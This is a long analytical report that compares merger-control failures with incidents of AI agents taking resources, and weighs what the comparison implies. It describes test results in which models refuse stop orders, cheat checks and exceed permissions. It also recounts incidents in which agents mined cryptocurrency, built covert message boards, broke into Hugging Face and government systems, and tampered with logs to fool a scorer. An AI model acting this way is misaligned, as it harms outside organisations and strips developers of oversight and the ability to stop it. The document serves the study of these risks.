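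Much of the public evidence about the deal comes from the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), so it is one side's account. According to the FTC, Questcor had seen Synacthen as a threat since 2006 and had tried to buy it from Novartis in 2009. After that attempt failed, Questcor did not try again while it believed that nobody else wanted to bring the drug to the United States.

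In late 2011, without Questcor's knowledge, Novartis decided to sell the US rights to Synacthen. Three companies made formal offers, and each planned to price the drug well below Questcor's Acthar. Questcor learned in October 2012 that somebody else was trying to buy Synacthen and contacted Novartis immediately. Questcor had only vague plans for the drug and had done little of the usual checking, but it offered far more guaranteed money than the others. It won the rights on 11 June 2013 for at least $135 million, and probably $300 million in the end.

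The timing is the most persuasive part of this account. Questcor's senior managers had questioned whether Synacthen would be of any positive value to the company, yet only months later, once another firm wanted the drug, Questcor began pursuing it.

The price also makes sense as a way of protecting Acthar. Fourteen months later, the drug company Mallinckrodt bought Questcor for about $5.9 billion, nearly all of it for Acthar. If there was even a 5% chance that Synacthen would wipe out half of that value, avoiding the risk would have been worth about $148 million, more than the guaranteed price.

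People quickly noticed the deal and saw what was wrong with it. Within days, the New York Times ran a story about Questcor paying for the rights to a competitor's drug. By November 2013, Citron Research (2013), a harsh critic of Questcor, had repeated a newsletter's report that the FTC had opened a non-public investigation. Retrophin, one of the losing bidders, sued Questcor in 2014. It alleged that the contract provided for the possibility that the authorities would force Questcor to give up Synacthen, in which case Novartis would keep the $60 million it had already received and Questcor would still owe it more than $75 million. Mallinckrodt paid Retrophin $15.5 million to settle the suit in 2015, according to The National Law Review, which uses the purchase as an example of a deal that the firms did not have to report.

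Questcor and Novartis did not have to report the deal, so they did not have to wait before closing it. During a waiting period, the FTC could have demanded documents while three other companies still had near-final contracts with Novartis. If the FTC had stopped Questcor then, Novartis could have gone back to one of them. By the time the FTC filed its complaint in January 2017, the other companies' offers were nearly four years old.

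The FTC filed and settled the case at the same time. The settlement required Mallinckrodt and Questcor to pay $100 million and to license Synacthen to another company for infantile spasms and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder. They also had to give advance notice of any future purchase of US rights to an ACTH drug. BioWorld put the payment at about 35 days of Acthar sales. A Mallinckrodt spokesperson said the company still strongly disagreed with the allegations, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*.

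The trials Synacthen needed for US approval had not begun, and the FTC accepted that the drug might never be approved. The agency argued that removing even an uncertain threat was illegal if doing so was reasonably capable of helping Questcor keep its monopoly. On this view, an authority can act against a purchase without proving that the rival product would have succeeded. The FTC's case settled before any court ruled on this argument.

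The licence did not produce a quick competitor. In July 2017 the FTC approved transferring the rights to West Therapeutic Development, a spin-off from the company the FTC had first chosen. In October 2019 West's partner, Assertio Therapeutics (2019), announced that the US drug regulator had turned down West's application for a long-acting synthetic ACTH, mainly because the drug's effect on the body fell short of what was required. That application was for a diagnostic test, not for treating infants, and the product may not have used the Synacthen formula. In January 2022 ANI Pharmaceuticals (2022) launched a competing ACTH drug, Cortrophin Gel, for several autoimmune disorders, but it was a different product, unrelated to the settlement.

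*Killer Acquisitions* opens with this case and states that Questcor did not develop Synacthen. That needs qualifying, because Mallinckrodt kept the rights for other diseases and in July 2018 began a trial of MNK-1411 in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Fierce Pharma's *Mallinckrodt’s Acthar drama continues with $100M FTC settlement* had named that disease as the company's focus for Synacthen. Mallinckrodt told the Muscular Dystrophy Association that it stopped the trial in December 2019 after enrolling 44 of a planned 132 patients. The trial makes "bought and shut down" too simple a description, but it is weak evidence of what Questcor intended in 2013, because it began five years after the purchase and more than a year after the settlement.

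We can't know whether earlier action would have given patients a cheaper drug, because Synacthen might have failed no matter which company developed it. But three companies had been ready to spend their own money to find out, and the settlement could not restore that situation.

### Facebook and Instagram

The FTC had a better opportunity to stop Facebook's purchase of Instagram, because it reviewed the deal in 2012, before the companies combined. It let the deal go ahead. Instagram was a popular photo-sharing app with no advertising and almost no revenue. Its market share by revenue was therefore about zero, so the purchase barely changed the HHI. Any danger to competition depended on what Instagram might become, as it does with a drug still in development.

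In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, alleging that it had illegally kept a monopoly partly by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Meta in the case, calls this "regulator's remorse" about a deal the agency had initially approved. The objection has some merit, because a company that has passed a review will build its business around what it bought, and a lawsuit eight years later threatens that work. But "approved" is too strong, because the agency can still challenge a merger after letting it pass.

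According to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*, in 2022 Judge James Boasberg refused Meta's request to dismiss the FTC's revised complaint, but warned that the allegations might be hard to prove. In 2024 he mostly refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. The trial took six weeks in spring 2025, and he ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

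The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court to stop current or imminent violations of the law. According to Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), the judge therefore concluded that the FTC had to prove that Meta still held monopoly power, not just that it had held it in the past.

He then had to decide which companies Meta competed with. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a very small network called MeWe, in a market for "personal social networking". Meta would have a monopoly in a market that narrow. But as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, the judge found ample evidence that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube. He concluded that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included them.

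The judge in the FTC's case against Meta did not need to decide whether the company had been a monopolist when it made the purchases. His ruling was therefore narrower than the summary in Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026), which described it as a finding that the purchases did not violate antitrust law. At the start of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, he allowed that separate markets for social networking and social media might once have made sense, but he thought the landscape had changed markedly in the five years since the FTC sued. The agency might therefore have lost a case in 2025 that it could have won in 2020, and its case might have been stronger still in 2015.

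The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026. In a brief filed by late May, it argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta held a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that more than two dozen state attorneys general then backed the appeal. The appeal was still pending in late August.

If the judge's approach stands, a company may gain by prolonging a case, since the market could change before the trial. Before 1976, firms had a similar reason to draw out lawsuits. The FTC's approach would reduce that advantage.

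There is also a good argument for the judge's approach. An order to sell Instagram would be meant to restore future competition. If TikTok and YouTube already provide that competition, breaking up Meta would be disruptive and might not benefit users. But the FTC has little power in a case like this to remedy any harm users suffered in the meantime, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency can't use Section 13(b) to recover money for past harm.

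People also disagree about whether the FTC made a mistake at all in 2012. Meta's defenders argue that Instagram grew because Facebook owned it and could give a small start-up engineers, servers, spam protection and a ready-made advertising business. On this view, the FTC did not overlook a future giant, because Instagram became one only after the purchase.

Facebook's spending on engineers and servers plausibly explains at least some of Instagram's growth. Facebook did not shut Instagram down, so the purchase was not a killer acquisition. But Instagram was already popular, and another buyer or its own investors could have paid for engineers and servers. Nobody can observe how large Instagram would have become without Facebook, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the purchase.

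Growth is also the wrong measure of competition. Suppose Facebook's help doubled Instagram's users. The extra users gained something, but an independent Instagram half the size might have pushed Facebook to show fewer advertisements or collect less personal data, which would have helped users of either app. The model of killer acquisitions also allows for a buyer to finish a product, when that is cheap enough, and still reduce competition.

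### Licence-and-hire deals between AI companies

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires the people who built it. The start-up continues to exist and usually keeps the right to license its technology to others. Such deals often escape the automatic review that applies to mergers, even though the companies announce them publicly.

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several people from Inflection, an AI start-up. Inflection's founders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, which also made licensing arrangements with Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal inquiry in July and reached its decision on 4 September (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

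The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first had to decide whether Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff was a merger. UK law requires two "enterprises" to come under common control, and the law firm Weil describes how the CMA considered whether a team of employees could count as an enterprise. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA concluded that the deal was a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect that competition between the two companies' products would fall substantially.

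This took less than six months and is the only case in the table where the system seems to have worked as intended. The authority looked past the legal form of the deal, judged its likely effect and went no further, though it may have been wrong about the effect.

Several EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission over Illumina. In the United States, the FTC was also looking into the deal, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cleared of Antitrust Concerns by UK Watchdog Over Inflection AI Ties*.

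Google made a similar deal in August 2024, when it licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its two founders, both former Google employees. By May 2025 the press was reporting that the US Justice Department had begun to examine the deal. In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced that his agency would investigate such deals more generally, as Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to both agencies.

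On 24 December 2025, Nvidia announced an agreement with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference (running AI models after they have been trained). Nvidia would license Groq's chip designs and hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion, but Mogin Law's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* cites a later Reuters figure of about $17 billion. Nvidia's chips dominate the training of large AI models, but the company faced more competition in inference, where Groq was active.

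Groq did not file the agreement for antitrust review. Most of its software engineers and hardware designers moved to Nvidia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq, which remains a separate business and still runs its own cloud service. In August 2026 Groq announced that it was raising $350 million, with Nvidia, its competitor, planning to contribute.

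The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement, but the public learned of it only in September 2026. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* cites two unnamed people who know about the inquiry. They said the department was examining whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also said it might fine the company but would probably not make it reverse the deal. The department might also find that Nvidia had done nothing wrong.

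The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* identifies the department's difficulty, which is that Groq still exists, the licence is non-exclusive and the engineers may leave Nvidia whenever they like. All of this can be true of a company that can no longer compete as it did before. Nvidia made a similar deal with Poolside, another AI company, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 of its staff. Each deal may have a reasonable business explanation, but repeated use of the same structure makes it harder to believe that avoiding review played no part. An authority that examined the deals only one at a time could miss this pattern, just as it could miss a chain that grows by buying one clinic after another.

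The ordinary fine for failing to report a merger would do little to discourage such deals. At the 2021 maximum of $43,792 a day, a full year's fine would be about $16 million, less than a thousandth of $20 billion. A firm that expected to gain even slightly from avoiding review could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

Reversing the deal would be difficult in any case. When a court orders a chain to sell a clinic, most of the staff and patients will stay with the clinic, but a court can't order engineers to return to their former employer or make them forget what they have learned since leaving. In March 2026, less than three months after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was building Groq's technology into a new computing platform.

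## AI systems that took resources without permission: tests and incidents

An AI agent takes a resource without permission when it uses compute, money, accounts or access that nobody granted it for its task. Whether an agent will do this depends on both its ability and its inclination, since an agent that can break into a server may never try. Controlled tests can measure the two separately. Known incidents mostly involve agents that had both, because failed attempts leave much less to notice.

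### What agents are able to do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, tests whether models can complete separate tasks that an AI system would need to carry out to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), success on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that the tests are simplified and that passing them does not mean a model could copy itself under real conditions.

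One reason for caution is that an agent must complete every step to replicate. If replication took five steps and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Its chances would be higher if it could retry failed steps, but lower if a cloud provider noticed the first failure and closed its account.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* mentions an agent, built by the engineer Dan Botero, that set out to find a job without being prompted. We can't tell from one story how often agents look for work unprompted or how much they would earn.

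### How often agents take more than a task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured AI models' inclination to seek power. The researchers put seven models in charge of a Linux computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's actions should not affect anything outside, and gave them ordinary administrators' jobs. They defined the minimum resources and permissions each job needed, and counted taking more as power-seeking. For example, one job was to create an account that could only read the system's logs. An agent that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would have gone beyond the minimum.

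Each run consisted of ten jobs in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. Some runs included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the automatic checks, and some included a message that people would review its work for shortcuts. Every model did ten runs with neither message, ten with each message alone and ten with both, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models.

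Another AI system, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 jobs as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed in 40 cases and considered the other 11 harmless. The researchers then corrected each model's rate for the judge's mistakes. Let *p* be the share of a model's jobs that the judge flagged, *s* the share of real cases that it catches and *h* the share of harmless jobs that it correctly passes. The corrected rate is

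(*p* + *h* − 1) / (*s* + *h* − 1)

The judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless jobs, so *h* is 99.6%. The researchers assumed *s* was 100%. With these values, the correction lowers each rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Score for cheating on a job's tests (0 to 1) | Score for resisting an order to stop (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
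| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

The 40 confirmed cases are 1.4% of all jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably accounts for more than half of them, since 5.56% of its 400 jobs is about 22. This model often began jobs further down the list before anyone had assigned them, guessing what they involved from their names. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination. An agent that does unassigned work exceeds its permission, but it isn't gathering resources for later use.

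Taking resources was rarer than power-seeking in general. On the same scale from 0 to 1, acquiring unneeded resources scored about 0.009 on average, compared with 0.024 for making unnecessary changes to the computer. Concealment was the rarest of the five behaviours, at about 0.0025.

The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common overall. The judge flagged 7 of the 700 jobs in which models received only the threat, and 14 of the 700 in which they received neither message. But Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat by often going back to repair earlier jobs when its pass rate fell below 70%, and it openly gave the threshold as its reason.

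Models exceeded the minimum in 8.7% of the jobs that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This might mean that agents seek extra powers when they get stuck. But the pattern was clear in only two individual models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini's guesswork may explain part of the pattern.

The refusals to stop are more worrying than the power-seeking rates. In some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert that ordered it to abandon its job and included a code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both questioned whether the alert was genuine. An agent in charge of a real computer should guard against impostors, so these refusals don't show that it was trying to stay in control, but they still mean that a person can't stop it with the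 alert. The power-seeking rates don't count the refusals, although the researchers' own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

The low rates are also reliable only if the judge missed almost nothing. Reviewers checked 51 randomly chosen jobs that it had passed and found no power-seeking. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 5.7%, which would mean more than 150 undetected cases among the 2,749 jobs that the judge passed. The reviewers then checked more jobs and again found nothing, which makes so high a miss rate unlikely, but the paper doesn't give the number of additional jobs. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but those cases were much more blatant than an agent quietly keeping a spare password.

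The main limitation is time, because ten short jobs give an agent few chances to benefit from extra resources. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last days or weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also since released stronger models than those tested, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

An agent's inclination to break rules also depends on whether it can finish its task without breaking them. Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one of Anthropic's tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Anthropic stressed that the model could not have completed the task any other way. This rate can't be compared directly with those from *SysAdmin*, because every job in *SysAdmin* had an honest solution.

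### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

The clearest report of an agent diverting compute is a short account in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The paper describes how the team built an AI agent called ROME.

A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for digital coins. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

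The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the commands that caused it. In one case, an agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. The team also found that processors assigned to training had been used for mining. None of the agents' tasks included or required these actions.

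Network security revealed the mining, which the team had not detected from its measurements of the agent's progress. The agent used processors that already belonged to the training project, so it did not need to obtain new machines. The mining slowed training and raised the team's bill, but either effect is easy to blame on something else.

The timing is good evidence that code run by an agent produced the traffic, but weaker evidence that the agent set out to mine. Software the agent downloaded might have contained a hidden miner, or someone might have planted instructions in material it read. In either case, the logs would still show the agent starting the commands, and the task would still not have mentioned mining. An employee could also have set up the mining, but then it would be odd for it to coincide so regularly with the agent's activity.

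The description of the incident in *Let It Flow* leaves out some basic facts that would help to settle the matter. Miners normally have their coins sent to a particular account, whose owner would be an obvious suspect, but the paper does not name the account. It also doesn't report how many processors were involved, how long the mining went on or whether it earned anything.

ROME may not have been the model responsible. The team describes the incident in a passage about producing training data, much of which they produced by having established models, including Anthropic's Claude, carry out tasks. In the same passage, the team attributes the incident to reinforcement learning, a later stage of ROME's training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. If one of the established models did the mining, ROME's own training can't have caused it.

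The team calls the mining and the remote connection "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools. The phrase could mean that the agent sought coins or compute as a means to some goal, or only that the behaviour was a by-product of training. It is hard to see how coins would have helped with a programming task. The case therefore supports the claim that an agent can divert compute for some time before anyone understands why, but it is poor evidence that this agent was pursuing wealth or power.

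The researchers responded by making training examples of safe behaviour, and Axios reports that they also tightened the model's restrictions. Neither they nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what is known about its origins comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

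In May 2026, OpenAI was training experimental models by reinforcement learning. In many of the exercises, agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software. Other agents found the service and began leaving messages too. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and by 26 June they had administrator-level access to the service.

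An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet use in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. Security staff opened an investigation the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board, though the people leading the response did not know the board existed or understand what the communication meant. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

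The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved exercises made up 93% of those discussed on the new board. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and security flaws to enter Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its internal messaging.

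Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an attack by an autonomous AI system. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was among those affected. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

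The agents took far more than their task required. Most already had the correct answer to their exercise but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the others. Of the incidents described here, this one most closely matches the argument that agents with different goals will seek the same means. These agents had similar goals, though, and OpenAI had trained them in ways that rewarded some cheating. OpenAI also found that rates of probing and unauthorised communication had risen during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

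The agents' gains also outlasted individual tasks. The first message board was in use from 12 May to 4 July, and during that time OpenAI began training a new model that could read what earlier agents had left there. An agent could therefore start with knowledge and access that it had not gained itself, while the people responsible for containing it did not know the board existed. This was covert accumulation on a small scale, though the agents gathered mostly know-how and credentials and held no money.

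Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left. One stopped because it had no authority to attack a real company, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel, and that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to deceive the scoring program.

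Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI chose. It therefore left out the eight weeks in which agents first learned to communicate and passed on what they had gained. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for most of that story, including its explanation of why staff did not recognise the problem sooner.

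Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI admits that it had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and says that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but a company also needs to control its agents before release.

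### Other systems entered in 2026

The Hugging Face breach led companies to look through their old records. OpenAI soon found that its agents had entered four more outside services in the same episode, as Abdullahi (2026) reported on 30 July in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests, the oldest from April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives those dates. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Anthropic found all three in a review prompted by the Hugging Face breach.

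The next big group of disclosures came in late September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes most of those in the table.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, entered by OpenAI's agents | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, paused some training and admitted outside investigators |
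| Three organisations, entered by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, in a review after the Hugging Face breach | 30 July | Anthropic later commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, entered by OpenAI's agents | Early July at the latest | OpenAI told the portal's operator after 84 days | Late September | Australia's prime minister announced the breach |
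| Outside chatbot, contacted by an OpenAI model in training | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | Late September | Engineers stopped the run, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models |

OpenAI's agents reached public and non-public files on the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays health and social benefits. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach by 25 September. If OpenAI had told the agency by then, a delay of 84 days puts the breach in early July at the latest. So agents had probably entered a government system before the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned of it more than two months after that attack.

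In the same week, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed US government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. It also reported 53 cases in which images that ChatGPT users had provided ended up on image-hosting sites. These cases were serious privacy failures, but they gave the agents nothing that would help them later.

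Google's Gemini models also entered other companies' systems, according to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*.

Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, calls this the first such report to the agency. The case would be comparable to the others only if nobody had told the agent to break in, because an agent directed by a criminal would have been doing what its user wanted.

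### How quickly people noticed and responded

Good detection does not guarantee a quick response. In the 20 September case, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume them only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

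That was OpenAI's second pause in two months. After the Hugging Face breach, it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. In both cases, the company chose when to stop and would decide when to start again. OpenAI reports that the pauses significantly delayed its research. But both came after an incident, and the safeguards added since July had not prevented the second one.

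Outsiders usually wait much longer to hear about an incident. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 public cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay from first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version of the agents.

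OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach eight days after the main attack ended and 70 days after the first unauthorised note, on 12 May. The longer delay matters more for accumulation, because the agents had been exchanging messages for two months by the time they reached Hugging Face.

### What access does and doesn't show

Most of these cases were break-ins that brought no lasting gain. Agents read files, copied data and obtained credentials, usually while trying to complete a test, and owners could cut off the agents' access once they found out. In these accounts, no agent obtained money or kept control of an outside computer for long. The message board of May to July and the mining reported by ROME's developers come closer to accumulating resources, but both took place on the developers' own machines.

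The number of known cases will probably grow. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers any action that an independent evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Free Press Journal's summary adds that many of the incidents are not public and that most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

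Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. The figure does not mean that there were tens of thousands of break-ins, but its size makes the few serious cases harder to find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's disclosures had been slower than he would have liked. Its staff were still working through petabytes of agents' logs, according to Asianet Newsable.

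The table omits cases that nobody has discovered and cases that a company has discovered but not disclosed. Some are missing only because incidents take time to become public. If the median delay of 70 days also applied to newer cases, about half of the incidents that began in late July and will eventually become public would still have been unknown in early October. The true delay is probably longer, because the table includes only incidents that have already become public.

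The discovered cases also tended to be easy to notice. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a burst of firewall alerts, OpenAI's security staff first intervened after an outage, and Hugging Face saw intruders in its own servers. An agent that used a little idle compute on a machine it already controlled, without probing other networks or overloading anything, might have produced none of these signs.

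## What the merger evidence does and does not imply about AI

Merger records can't show that an AI system would try to build up power, or that it would succeed. They can help answer the narrower question of whether people reliably stop a build-up of power when they could. Applying the answer to AI assumes that people oppose only what they notice, that small gains escape their notice, and that small gains can add up to enough power to make opposition useless. The merger studies support the first claim well and the last hardly at all.

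Firms buy rivals because it is profitable, but whether AI systems would have a motive to gather resources covertly needs separate evidence. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace argues that for almost any human goal, trying to take over the universe would require far more effort than it was worth. For example, ruling the universe might help someone a little in finding a romantic partner, but people don't look for one that way. She thinks it is an open, empirical question whether AI systems would find taking over so much easier that it would be worth trying.

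This objection works better against the idea of a sudden takeover than against the idea of small gains. An agent stuck on a task may find one extra password worth taking, even if attempting a takeover would make no sense. Azarm and colleagues confirmed that models went beyond what a task needed in 1.4% of their tests. These small excesses could matter if the gains lasted and could be combined, but few met those conditions.

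### Opposition and notice

The dialysis deals are the best evidence that opposition depends on notice. The FTC often intervened in purchases that had to be reported, but hardly ever in exempt ones that threatened competition just as much.

Officials knew about the Synacthen and Instagram purchases and stopped neither, so notice alone does not ensure that they will act. This does not weaken the inference to AI, because it means a system could gain power unopposed whether or not officials know what it is doing.

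A better objection is that stopping an AI system requires much less evidence than stopping a merger. An authority has to convince a court that a deal may lessen competition, whereas a developer can shut down its own model on suspicion alone, because the model has no legal right to keep running. Even a little notice might therefore be very useful.

However, developers have reasons not to act. A merger authority earns nothing from the deals it allows, whereas a developer sells what its AI produces and loses money while the system is off. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, describes a hypothetical system whose job is to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, which impresses its developers, and they give it more resources and freedom. Later, ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and it learns to work around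 them. The developers know about the early gains in this hypothetical case, but people are often slow to question gains that they share.

Being noticed also constrains an AI system less as the system becomes more capable. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that whether an AI system's attempt to gain power succeeds depends on both its capability and the strength of the opposition. Even a very large firm normally obeys a final court order to sell a clinic, but noticing an AI system's gains might not be enough to stop it if it could resist a shutdown. People therefore have to notice the gains while they can still reverse them, and they have to do so earlier when the system is more capable.

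### No exempt zone, and nobody adding up

A chain that buys a $4 million clinic follows the reporting rules, because the law exempts deals below a published threshold. AI systems have no such exemption. An agent that takes even one password nobody granted it has exceeded its permission, and anyone who finds out has a reason to act, however small the gain.

AI systems usually can't own anything. Grace describes a possible future in which they hold no property, receive no pay and are widely distrusted, which together keep them from gaining much power. An AI agent's money has to be in an account in someone else's name, and that person can empty the account without going to court, whereas a chain that has bought a clinic keeps it until a judge orders otherwise.

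But a rule without an exemption protects people only if somebody checks compliance. No authority is responsible for adding up what AI systems hold. A cloud company knows what compute it rents out, a bank knows about payments, and an employer knows about accounts on its own network. An AI agent could take a little from each without any of them seeing an alarming total.

An authority adding up these holdings would also have to know which of them belonged to the same actor. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell the story of a householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection.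 The agent and its copies might count as one actor or as eighteen, and it is unclear whether the other models should be counted with them.

Merger control has a milder form of this problem. If four of ten equal firms secretly had the same owner, the HHI would be 2,200, but an authority that counted ten owners would calculate 1,000. The problem is milder because an investigator can usually identify a company's owners. Copies of a model may work towards one goal without sharing an account, a machine or any record that links them, or may share all of these while working on unrelated tasks.

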